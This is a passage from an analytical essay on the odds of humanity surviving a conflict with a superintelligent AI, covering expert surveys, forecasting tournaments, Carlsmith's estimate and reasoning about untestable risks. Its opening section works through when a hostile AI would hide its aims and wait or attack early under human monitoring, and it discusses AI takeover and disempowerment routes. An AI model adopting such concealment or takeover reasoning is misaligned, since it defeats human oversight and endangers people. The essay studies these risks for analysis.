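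The risk of discovery would still affect how long an AI waited. Suppose it has a 40% chance of winning if it attacks now, a 95% chance in two and a half years, and no chance if humans discover its aims first. If the chance of discovery is 10% a year, waiting gives it

0.9^2.5 × 0.95 ≈ 73%,

so it should wait. If the chance of discovery is 50% a year, waiting gives it only about 17%, and it should attack now. Good monitoring could therefore push a hostile AI into acting early, while it still needed human workers. In this example that is better for humans, since the AI's chance of winning is 40% instead of 73%, but they would face the conflict sooner.

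The other solution is to keep some people alive, as Sable does. AI Impacts thinks an AI would find it hard to persuade or force all the necessary workers to cooperate, because they live in many countries and differ in their politics. But governments and companies already get those workers to cooperate, mostly by paying them and without telling them what the whole system is for. An AI that controlled the companies could do the same. A commenter on the essay objects more generally that it overstates the AI's difficulties because it includes no serious attempt to solve them from the AI's side.

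An AI's dependence on human labor is good evidence against it killing everyone soon, but much weaker evidence that humans would stay in charge or survive in the long run. In a conflict, it would give people some bargaining power, because they could threaten the AI's survival by refusing to work. They would gradually lose that power as machines became able to do their jobs.

### Losing power without a battle

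People could also become unnecessary without any AI planning it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because they cannot function without humans. Voters and consumers push these institutions toward what they want, but the institutions also need workers, taxpayers and soldiers, so they have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and willing to cooperate. Even the worst governments relied on people, which limited how long they could ignore basic human needs.

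If AI can do nearly all the work people do, better and more cheaply, companies that insist on human workers lose business to those that don't. Workers have received about 60% of US income for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of the US economy. As wages disappear, people have less to spend, so businesses have less reason to produce what people want. A government that gets most of its revenue from taxes on AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens.

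Kulveit and colleagues argue that losses in one area, such as the economy, would make the others harder to defend. If people tried to use politics to protect their economic position, companies could use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion. This could happen even if the AIs were not hostile, did not cooperate with each other, and did exactly what their owners wanted.

Kulveit and colleagues call the milder outcome relative disempowerment. Suppose, with invented figures, that humans receive 60% of all income today, that their income grows by 2% a year and that the whole economy grows by 20% a year. After 30 years people are about 80% richer, because 1.02³⁰ ≈ 1.8, but their share has fallen to

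60% × (1.02/1.20)³⁰ ≈ 0.5%.

People could enjoy the prosperity for decades without noticing that they no longer controlled much. In absolute disempowerment, they also become unable to meet basic needs, because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in extinction, which would be an exception to the RAND team's claim that extinction requires someone to deliberately pursue it.

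Comparisons with armies don't apply to this route, because nobody attacks. The AIs need only be cheaper and better workers than people. Strictly speaking, the route also falls outside the conditional survival odds, which assume a conflict. But it could change the odds in a later conflict, because after 30 years of the growth just described, humans would enter it with very little of the world's wealth and industry.

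*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they combine the gradual loss of human power with uninterrupted progress in AI. That combination needs defending, because AI development depends on investors, stable governments and international trade, and a society in which most people had lost their incomes might not provide these for long. The claim that the loss would be permanent also needs its own argument, since handing over work permanently disempowers people only if they lose every realistic way of taking back control. As Sienicki and Sienicki observe, people who delegate a great deal may still keep the right to make the final decision, alternatives to the systems they rely on, and institutions that can change the arrangement.

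### What a scenario can establish

Stories about the future become more convincing as they become more specific, although each added event makes them less likely. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the coming year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that it and the United States would then suspend relations. The second group's estimates were about three times as high, even though two events together can't be more likely than one of them alone. The invasion gave a reason for the break, which made the break easier to imagine.

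*AI 2027* describes a specific sequence of events, and each added step makes the whole sequence less likely. For example, if a story has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening given the earlier ones, the whole story has a probability of 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Kokotajlo and his colleagues say they are not particularly attached to this exact sequence. They chose to be specific because a story in which the AI just finds some way to win would have taught them little about where things could go wrong.

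But the chance of extinction is not the chance of one story about it. If the story ends in extinction, then

P(extinction) ≥ P(story),

because other stories could lead to the same end. A single scenario therefore gives at most a lower limit, and a very low one if the story is detailed. It gives no useful number at all unless somebody can estimate the probability of each step. Until then it shows only that the author knows of no step that is impossible. Many published versions do not go even that far. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) notes that discussions of a sudden loss of control tend to pay less attention to concrete scenarios and risk models. Its own diagram of the danger goes from a superintelligent AI to weapons and drones, and from there to extinction.

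To set an upper limit on the risk of extinction, one has to find something that every route to it requires. Suppose the RAND team is right that an AI cannot wipe out humanity while it depends on human maintainers, and suppose there is a 30% chance that it ever becomes independent of them. Then the chance of extinction by a deliberate attack is at most 30%, whatever the AI plans. This kind of argument is stronger than a search through possible plans, but the requirement must hold for plans nobody has thought of, and over the whole period in question, because an AI that depends on people in 2030 may no longer do so in 2050.

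Sienicki and Sienicki similarly warn that blocking a step reduces the risk from pathways that need it, but that others may avoid it. Protecting nuclear weapons, for example, would not reduce the risk of gradual disempowerment.

It is also tempting to treat a failed search for a route as evidence that none exists. How good that evidence is depends on how likely the searchers were to find one. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that a workable route exists, and that the analysts would find it with probability d if it did. After they report that they found nothing, your probability should be

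(1 − d) / (2 − d).

If they would have found nine routes out of ten, the probability falls to about 9%. If they would have found only one in ten, it is still 47%, hardly lower than before. The lower value of d, one in ten, seems closer to the truth for a conflict with a superintelligence, which might use options that its opponents do not know exist. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that a threat that is hard to conceive of is not necessarily improbable.

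The RAND team based its conclusion about nuclear war on the number of warheads and the area they could affect, and a more intelligent AI would have the same warheads, at least until it built more. The team's doubts about whether an AI could avoid detection or reach isolated communities depend much more on how cleverly the AI acts, so they are weaker evidence about a superintelligence.

A reader of the Observatory's reply complained that anyone who says RAND overlooked a route to human defeat should name one. That is too much to ask, since people can expect a defeat without being able to describe it, just as a chess player can expect to lose to a much stronger opponent without predicting the moves. But people who say that humans cannot foresee the route cannot use their own scenarios as strong evidence of defeat, because humans would also be poor judges of which plans would work. They have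 to rely on the general argument that a far more capable side finds a way to win.

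## What experts and forecasters estimate

Many AI researchers and professional forecasters have given numerical estimates of the danger from AI. Nearly all of these estimates are for the overall risk, so they depend on whether a large capability gap and a conflict ever arise, as well as on whether humans would survive the conflict.

### Surveys of AI researchers

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, report a survey of four groups of experts, conducted in 2012 and 2013. The experts were asked to assume that machines with human-level abilities would exist one day. They gave about one chance in three that the long-run result would be "bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity, though "bad" could mean much less than extinction.

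Katja Grace has led the largest series of surveys since then, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, as she explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) covers the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading AI journals. In the survey's main question on risk, as worded in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), respondents estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median of 1,321 answers was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

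AI Impacts ran the next survey in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026. The median answer to the same general question had risen to 10% and the mean to 18.3%, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio.

The doubled median overstates the change in respondents' views. People tend to answer such questions with round numbers like 5% or 10%. Across the three versions of the question in the 2024 survey, 51% of respondents answered 10% or more. If a few percent of respondents had answered 5% instead, the median would have been below 10%. The mean rose by only about two percentage points.

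About 10% of the 19,874 people invited replied, and AI Impacts then removed those it had invited by mistake, leaving 1,580 respondents. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less in the conferences and journals from which AI Impacts drew its list. The answers were more than 18 months old when they were published.

Small changes in a question's wording can change the answers a lot. In the same survey, respondents gave machines an even chance of doing every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked about automating every *occupation*, they gave an even chance by 2098. In 2023, some respondents answered a narrower version of the risk question, about extinction or disempowerment caused by human inability to control advanced AI. Their median was 10%, twice the median for the broader question, although the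 narrower outcome can't be more likely than the broader one that includes it.

Estimates depend even more on who is asked. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the audience of a public event on AI risk at Harvard answered nearly the same question, and their mean estimate before the event began was 50.5%. People who already worry about AI are more likely to attend such an event or agree to an interview about the danger. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes twelve interviews with current and former employees of AI companies. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about half, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more. The organizers found people through their own contacts and acknowledge that the group is not representative.

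### Superforecasters and domain experts

AI researchers know how AI systems work, but few have a record of accurate predictions. *Superforecasters*, people who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments, do have one. Ezra Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Participants made forecasts, exchanged arguments in teams and could win prizes for accuracy and persuasive reasoning.

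The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median AI expert put it at 3%. Months of argument did little to narrow the gap.

Participants also estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The medians were 2.13% for superforecasters and 12% for AI experts. Dividing the extinction figure by the catastrophe figure gives a rough idea of how likely each group thought it that such a catastrophe would end in extinction:

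0.38 / 2.13 ≈ 18% for superforecasters, and 3 / 12 = 25% for AI experts.

Dividing one median by another may not give the ratio a typical participant had in mind. But if these ratios are roughly right, the groups disagreed mainly about whether AI would cause a catastrophe, and much less about whether humanity would survive one. Neither ratio gives humanity's odds of surviving a conflict with a superintelligence, because the catastrophes include those caused by people using AI as a weapon.

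In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute compared the tournament's short-range forecasts with what had happened. Superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate overall. Participants who forecast the near future well did not give consistently higher or lower estimates of long-term risk than the others. The comparison therefore gives no reason to prefer 0.38% to 3%, or the reverse.

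Both groups underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%. An AI reached it in July 2025. Across this question and three about AI test scores, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. These errors are a reason to expect a large capability gap sooner than the participants did, but they aren't evidence of how a conflict would go.

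The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports newer estimates, from May and June 2026. This time, forecasters considered separate scenarios for AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI remains a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it matches or exceeds the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

| Who answered | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|
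| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment from AI, with no deadline | 5% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | The same | 10% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | The same | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people, by 2100 | 2.13% |
| AI experts, 2022 | The same | 12% |
| AI experts, 2026 | The same, if progress to 2030 is slow | 2% |
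| AI experts, 2026 | The same, if progress to 2030 is rapid | 10% |

In the 2026 survey, the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave 62%. Superforecasters therefore expect AI to do serious harm, but they seem to doubt that the harm would grow enough to kill a large part of humanity. Some forecasters explained that earlier disasters would lead to protective laws first.

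### Carlsmith's six steps

Harm growing in this way is also the fifth of the six steps in Carlsmith's estimate. Each probability in the table assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

| Step, by 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build powerful AI systems that plan and understand power, at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| 2. They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
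| 3. Systems that would not seek power are much harder to build than attractive ones that would | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith puts the fifth step at 40% partly because a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, falls far short of defeating humanity. He expects defenders to have better ways of detecting and resisting hostile AI than people had in 2021, including help from AI systems that still do what people want. A frightening failure could also lead governments to recall products or ban entire kinds of systems. He notes that several countries cut back on nuclear power after accidents, and that people have refrained from cloning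 humans.

But he also thinks the situation would already be dire if AI systems had done that much damage. Very fast progress would leave little time to learn from failures. Safe systems might also cost more or work less well than unsafe ones, which would leave careful defenders with worse AI than their attackers. And a clear warning may not be enough, since people have known about climate change for decades without solving it.

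Because Carlsmith's argument does not require a large capability gap, the 40% is an average over systems of very different ability. Suppose a quarter of the cases involve a very large gap, and humans lose 95% of those. If they lose about 22% of the rest, the average is

0.25 × 0.95 + 0.75 × 0.22 ≈ 40%.

But the average is also about 40% if humans lose only half of the cases with a very large gap and 37% of the rest, so Carlsmith's figure is consistent with either view.

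His fourth step also requires visible damage, so by the fifth step humans know something has gone badly wrong. A superintelligence that waited until it was ready to win might give no such warning. The fifth step ends in disempowerment, which many people could survive.

His total is also a poor guide to his views on the fifth step. If he had thought defeat certain there, the total would have been 12.8% instead of 5.1%. In May 2022 he raised his total to more than 10% without giving new figures for the separate steps. He could have reached 10% by raising only the fifth step, from 40% to about 78%, or by raising each of the first five steps by the same proportion, which would have put the fifth at only about 46%. His revision therefore doesn't show whether he became more pessimistic about a conflict or just expected powerful AI sooner.

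Carlsmith calls his numbers unstable and subjective. He also says most of the people he discusses AI with are friends and colleagues who already worry about it, and he expects this to distort his judgment in ways that are hard to correct.

### Has anyone estimated the conditional odds?

No published survey or forecasting tournament appears to have asked experts how likely humans are to survive a conflict with a far more capable AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's rapid scenario comes close on capability, since its AI matches or surpasses the best humans, but it doesn't specify a very large gap or assume a conflict. If all the danger in that scenario came from conflict, the 10% would be the chance of a conflict multiplied by the chance that it kills more than a tenth of humanity. An expert could reach 10% with an 11% chance of conflict and a 91% chance of that many deaths if one occurs,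 or with 50% and 20%.

An overall estimate does set a limit in one direction. Since each factor is at most 1, the overall risk can't be higher than the chance that humans fail to survive a conflict:

P(G) × P(C | G) × P(not S | G and C) ≤ P(not S | G and C).

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) collects estimates of "doom" by well-known people, with the caution that they define the word differently. If we treat all of them as estimates of extinction through conflict with AI, Yudkowsky's figure of more than 95% implies that humans would have less than a 5% chance of surviving such a conflict if one happened. The figure from Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, is 20%, which is consistent with any chance of surviving a conflict from zero to 80%. The figure from Yann LeCun, another pioneer, is below 0.01%, which is consistent with practically any chance.

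The same applies to most figures in the news. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%. This shows only that he thinks the chance of losing a conflict is more than 10%, and he may think it is far higher.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on the list, has published something closer to a conditional estimate. In a 2023 post about his views on "doom", he gave a 22% chance that AI systems would take over and an 11% chance that most humans would die because of a takeover. Dividing the second by the first gives a 50% chance that a takeover would kill most people, so the chance that at least some humans would survive one is 50% or higher. His estimate covers takeovers of any kind, including by systems much weaker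 than a superintelligence, but it shows that the chances of defeat and extinction can differ widely.

Researchers could include the missing question in a new survey. Respondents would assume that a conflict has just begun with an AI that outthinks every human organization, then estimate the chance that any humans are alive ten and a hundred years later. They would give separate estimates for an AI confined to a few data centers and for one that already runs factories and power grids. Nobody could check the answers, but they would show whether people who give the same overall risk also agree about the odds of surviving a conflict.

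### The reasons people give

*Why They Disagree* examines experts' arguments about the gap instead of their numerical estimates. Koçak, Puranam and Truong used several language models to extract the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-form interview series that often covers AI. They found 209 conclusions about existential risk, 106 of them pessimistic and 87 optimistic, and grouped the arguments by the cause each relied on.

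The catalog contains 115 pessimistic chains of reasoning. Only six, from four speakers, rest mainly on the idea that a large gap in intelligence makes AI impossible to control. The most common argument, with 14 chains from 12 speakers, is that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would eliminate humanity. In ten more chains, the argument is that AI would improve itself until it escaped human control, and in another three, it is that a first failure would leave no second chance. These three arguments also depend partly on humans being unable to win, but even with the first six chains included, they make up less than a third of the total. Other pessimists worry about dictators or terrorists using AI, or about people becoming unnecessary.

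The optimists rarely claim that humans could beat a superintelligence. Their most common argument, made in ten chains, is that there is no credible path to one soon. In eight chains they argue that the danger comes from people misusing AI, not from AI acting for itself, and in six that AI would have no drive to dominate because it did not evolve. Because these speakers deny that the gap in intelligence or the conflict will occur, their low estimates of the overall risk are not evidence that they would expect humans to survive a conflict if one happened. A few do address how a conflict would go, including four who rely on human safeguards such as kill switches and two who expect rival AIs to hold each other back.

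LeCun, for example, expects new AI techniques to spread quickly, so that no one keeps a decisive lead, and he expects people to have AI assistants at least as smart as any AI that attacks them. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, whose estimate on the list is 99.9%, expects AI systems to keep improving and modifying themselves, and he argues that a single failure could be final. Because LeCun is picturing a conflict without a large gap in intelligence, he could agree with Yampolskiy about what would happen if the gap were large and still think the danger negligible.

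Podcast guests are not a random sample of experts, and people don't always say what convinced them. Language models sorted the arguments, though two human reviewers accepted 196 of 200 extracted chains without reservation. The counts are good evidence that the public debate is mostly about whether a superintelligence will exist and what its goals will be, but weaker evidence of how many experts privately believe humans would lose.

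Koçak and colleagues compared optimists with pessimists and found that about 40% of their basic disagreements were about cause and effect, 26% were about forecasts, and 11% were about values. Only 19% were about present or past facts, so more facts about today's systems might change few minds unless they also showed how a conflict would work.

### What agreement among experts can show

We trust weather forecasters partly because they find out the next day whether they were right. Nobody has had such practice at predicting conflicts with a superintelligence, because none has ever happened. AI researchers know a lot about whether AI is likely to become far more intelligent than humans. But the outcome of a conflict also depends on war, disease, industry and politics, and most AI researchers are not experts in those subjects.

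Averaging many answers helps only if people make different mistakes. If n estimates have errors of the same typical size, and any two errors have correlation ρ, their average is as accurate as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent estimates. AI Impacts analyzed 1,489 answers to its three risk questions in 2024. With a correlation of 0.1, they would be worth about ten independent estimates, and with 0.5, about two. Nobody knows the true correlation, but researchers who read the same papers and use the same systems probably share many of their mistakes.

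The surveys are still useful evidence that concern extends well beyond a few activists and that most AI researchers do not regard disaster as certain. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports another survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favored slowing or stopping the most advanced development. But someone might favor slowing down because of a 2% risk, so this result doesn't show what odds the respondents would give.

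Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was not unreasonable, but said in the same interview that "Nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. The two statements are consistent if the 10% means that he finds the danger too plausible to ignore and has no good argument for a much higher or lower figure.

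When informed people give estimates hundreds of times apart, the evidence they share can't be strong enough to settle the question. In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether such disagreement persists after people hear each other's arguments, by having 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 skeptics discuss the subject at length. At the end, the worried group's median estimate of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 20% and the skeptics' was 0.12%, both close to where they had started.

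## How to reason about odds that cannot be tested

Nobody can measure the odds of surviving a conflict with a superintelligence the way a hospital measures the danger of an operation, by counting the patients who survive. No such conflict has happened. After a total defeat, humanity would get no second attempt, and there might be nobody left to record the result.

### What survivors can learn from the past

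Estimates based on past disasters can be far too low, because nobody is left to record the ones that killed everyone. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) uses the example of a giant volcanic eruption. Suppose there was a 50% chance of one in the last million years, and humans had only a 10% chance of surviving it. Out of 100 such histories, 50 have no eruption, 5 have an eruption that people survive, and 45 end with nobody alive. People exist in 55 of the histories, but they find traces of an eruption in only 5. Survivors who relied on this record would put the chance of an eruption at 5 in 55, or about 9%, instead of the true 50%.

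In general, if the disaster has probability P and people survive it with probability Q, then

P(disaster happened | people exist) = PQ / (1 − P + PQ).

The expression approaches zero as Q does, however likely the disaster was. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have no confidence in using past records to estimate the odds of events that would certainly have killed everyone.

"Anthropic Shadow" is mainly about natural hazards, whose frequency we can underestimate because nobody would be alive to count the ones that caused our extinction. There are no past conflicts with a superintelligence to miscount, but it is easy to make the same mistake about AI. "We have survived every AI so far" will be true whenever anyone is alive to say it, so it is weak evidence that we are safe. The distortion is smaller for outcomes short of extinction, because people who had permanently lost control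 to an AI would still be around to know it.

One way to avoid the problem is to study the causes of a disaster instead of its past effects. Astronomers can count the asteroids that now cross the Earth's orbit, and that count doesn't depend on who survived earlier impacts. For AI, this means measuring the abilities of attackers and defenders before any conflict begins.

### How many trials would it take?

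Suppose humans really have a probability p of surviving a conflict with a superintelligence. The chance that they die out in all of n separate conflicts is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about e^(−np) when p is small. This falls to 5% when

np = ln 20 ≈ 3.

After n trials without a survivor, we can be 95% confident that the survival rate is below about 3/n (the *rule of three*). Showing by counting alone that humans have less than a 1% chance of survival would require about 300 comparable conflicts, all of them fatal. Thirty such conflicts would only show that the chance is below about 10%.

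Chess players can easily collect 300 games, and the Leela odds bots have played about a million. Even in chess, a short run of losses proves little. After n straight losses, the exact 95% upper limit on a player's chance of winning each game is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), so a player who loses five in a row could still have a 45% chance. There have been no conflicts with a superintelligence, so any survival rate from 0 to 100% is consistent with the record.

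The claim of near-certain defeat could be true even though it can't be tested. The estimate that an amateur has less than one chance in a million against Stockfish comes from a formula that fits millions of games between other players, not from a million games between the two. People can be very confident about something they have never tried if they have a good theory of it, but they can't be more confident in the result than in the theory.

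### When the argument might be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider a scientific report that puts the chance of some catastrophe at one in a billion. What the report really gives is the chance of catastrophe *if its argument is sound*. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

Suppose the report's argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening. The total risk is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's own figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

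The chance that the report is seriously flawed may be higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues infer from a study of retractions in medical journals that between one paper in a thousand and one in a hundred would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Specialists also make serious mistakes when they have every reason to be careful. In 1954 American scientists tested a nuclear bomb that they expected to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had overlooked a reaction involving one form of lithium.

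Another of their cases is the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in New York State. Before it started running, physicists calculated that the chance of it creating a kind of matter that could destroy the Earth was below two in a billion per year. Their argument had about 30 steps. If each step had one chance in 10,000 of containing an error, the chance of an error somewhere was about 0.3%, more than a million times the estimated risk. The accelerator had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the argument overlooked the missing witnesses. It relied partly on the Earth's survival so far, but observers would find their own planet intact even in a universe where most planets had been destroyed. Tegmark and Bostrom's corrected estimate of the risk was even lower, but nobody could have known that in advance.

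Ord and colleagues were writing about arguments that a disaster is very unlikely. They note that for arguments that something is very *likely*, doubt works in the opposite direction. Suppose somebody's argument implies that humans would survive only one conflict in 10,000. If there is a 10% chance that the argument is flawed, and humans would survive 40% of the time if it is, the odds of survival are

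0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.4 ≈ 4%,

which is 400 times higher than the argument implied.

Pessimists can answer that a flaw in their argument is not a reason to expect humans to win. Even if intelligence matters less than they thought, humans might still lose to a very large number of copies of an ordinary mind, as Karnofsky argues. If the two arguments were independent and each had a 10% chance of failing, both would fail only 1% of the time. But Karnofsky's argument shares an important assumption with Yudkowsky's, that the AIs could gain resources faster than humans could stop them. If that assumption has an 8% chance of being wrong, the chance that both arguments fail is at least 8%.

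### Mixing several accounts of a conflict

People who doubt their own argument can give some weight to several accounts of how a conflict would go. The weights and odds in this table are only illustrations.

| What decides the conflict | Weight | Odds of survival | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill: the AI finds a way to win from almost any starting position | 0.6 | 1% | 0.6 points |
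| Preparation: the outcome depends on monitoring, timing and trustworthy defensive AI | 0.3 | 40% | 12 points |
| Position: humans hold too much for any plan to work reliably | 0.1 | 90% | 9 points |
| Total | 1.0 | | 21.6% |

Someone with these weights thinks that humans would probably face an almost unbeatable opponent, but still gives them a 21.6% chance of surviving. If an essay convinces this person that humans' chance in a conflict decided by skill is 0.01% instead of 1%, the total falls only to 21.0%. If it instead convinces them to move ten percentage points of weight from skill to position, the total rises to 30.5%. Much of the debate about superintelligence is about how hopeless things would be if skill decided everything, which hardly affects the total.

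The calculation also shows how sure people must be to give very low odds. Suppose they think humans have a 0.01% chance of surviving if skill decides the conflict and a 40% chance otherwise. To put the overall chance below 1%, they must be more than 97% sure that skill would decide it.

Not every objection deserves a 10% weight, though. Ord and colleagues mention Yudkowsky's own point that if people could never justify probabilities below one in a million, nobody could run a lottery. A ticket holder can't raise the odds of winning to 5% by saying that probability theory might be wrong, because we understand lotteries very well. We understand conflicts with a superintelligence far less well, so a 10% weight on being wrong is much easier to defend. The weights are still judgments, and another person could reasonably choose different ones.

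### Choosing a reference class

People usually start judging an unfamiliar event by finding a *reference class*, a set of past cases similar enough to supply a base rate. To estimate how likely a driver is to crash, an insurer looks at other drivers of the same age in the same city. Choosing a reference class is harder for one-off events. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, quote the psychologist Philip Tetlock on whether Greece would leave the euro in 2015. No country had ever left, but forecasters could treat a Greek exit as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency.

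A conflict with a superintelligence fits several reference classes, which suggest very different odds. In wars since 1800 between very unequal sides, the weaker side won about 29% of the time. Most peoples who lost to better-armed conquerors survived, but many large animal species died out after encountering human hunters. People can therefore choose the class that supports the outcome they already expect.

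Most cases in a broad reference class are unlike the one in question, while a narrower class of closer matches has too few cases to be useful. For example, three defeats in three cases are consistent with a survival rate as high as 63%, by the exact version of the rule of three. There are no past cases in the class that matches, conflicts between humanity and something far more intelligent.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that extinction by AI, unlike extinction by asteroid, has no usable reference class. Nobody has seen an asteroid end a civilization, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and can estimate from them how often large ones happen. Physicists can also use data from nuclear tests to calculate how much dust would ruin the world's harvests. These estimates work because large asteroids obey the same physical laws as small ones.

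Extrapolating from the deaths AI has caused so far would not give a reliable estimate of the risk of extinction. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by titotal, explains that there are too few deaths to establish a trend. Any trend would probably imply a tiny chance of extinction, but it would describe today's technology, which is not what people are worried about.

The historical cases can still show whether to raise or lower an estimate. If an AI would have no use for human labor, for example, humans should expect worse odds than most conquered peoples had. But the cases don't show how much worse, so two careful people can reach very different estimates from the same cases.

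### Multiplying many steps

Breaking an event into steps is another way to estimate the odds of something that has never happened, but it can also go badly wrong. In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination for president. Silver gave him at most a 50% chance at each, which comes to no more than 2% overall. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* compares Silver's figures with prediction markets in late March 2016, when Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while the markets put it at 75%.

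Yudkowsky calls this mistake the *multiple-stage fallacy*. Silver knew that each probability should assume success in the earlier stages, but it is hard to imagine how much those successes would change your mind. A candidate who gets through four stages you expected to be difficult is probably much stronger than you thought.

The size of the error can be calculated. Suppose an AI has to overcome five obstacles to defeat humanity, and you don't know whether human defenses are weak or strong. If they are weak, it overcomes each obstacle with probability 90%, and if they are strong, with probability 10%. You think the two cases are equally likely, so the first obstacle looks like an even bet. If you treat all five that way, the AI's chance of winning is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. The correct answer is

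0.5 × 0.9⁵ + 0.5 × 0.1⁵ ≈ 30%.

Once the AI has overcome four obstacles, the defenses are almost certainly weak, so its chance of overcoming the fifth is 90% rather than 50%.

Arbital gives other reasons why multiplying the probabilities of steps tends to produce too low an answer. The event may not require every step. People also prefer moderate probabilities such as 60% to extreme ones such as 98%, so anyone who wants a low answer can get one by adding more steps.

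The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog used this method in a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. He put the chance of catastrophe at 2.6% by multiplying his estimates for five conditions: people build superintelligent agents (90%), ordinary training fails to make them safe (30%), better methods also fail (30%), no early scare leads humans to shut them down (40%), and the AIs are able to kill or disempower everyone (80%). Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, replied that the blogger had committed the fallacy. Harms objected, among other things, that the list leaves out other routes to disaster, such as a person using an obedient superintelligence as a weapon.

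Bentham's Bulldog had anticipated the charge and answered that he estimated each figure on the assumption that the earlier failures had already happened. The 80% figure is the relevant one for the odds of surviving a conflict, so he thinks the AIs would probably be able to win, despite his low total.

He also pointed out that people make the opposite mistake of forgetting that every step in a story has to happen, as the forecasters did when asked about a Soviet invasion of Poland.

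Pessimists can misuse long chains too. Harms gives an example in which humanity has to survive each of the next hundred years. A 99% chance of surviving any given year sounds cautious enough, but multiplying a hundred of them gives

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

for the chance that a superintelligence kills everyone. The 99% was a guess about years that nobody knows anything about, and repeating it turned it into a prediction of probable extinction.

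Yudkowsky advises against multiplying stages at all. This seems too strong, because the alternative is often a single guess with no stated reasons, and a list of steps at least shows where two people disagree. A useful precaution is to multiply the probabilities of the steps the AI needs in order to win, then do the same for the steps humans need in order to survive. The two results should add up to 100%. If each list has five steps at 60%, the results add up to only about 16%, so at least one of the lists must be badly wrong.

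### Ranges instead of single numbers

A single probability doesn't show how much evidence is behind it. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) illustrates this with a die. You have seen three of its six faces, one with a star and two blank. You might put the chance of rolling a star at 1/3, because one of the three faces you have seen has a star. But only one of the six faces definitely has a star, so your evidence for a star is 1/6. Up to four faces could have one, so the plausibility of a star is 4/6.

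Lohn calls the lower figure *Belief* and the upper one *Plausibility*. The gap between them is ignorance, which would shrink if you could look at the die's other faces or roll it many times, but no one can run repeated trials with a superintelligence.

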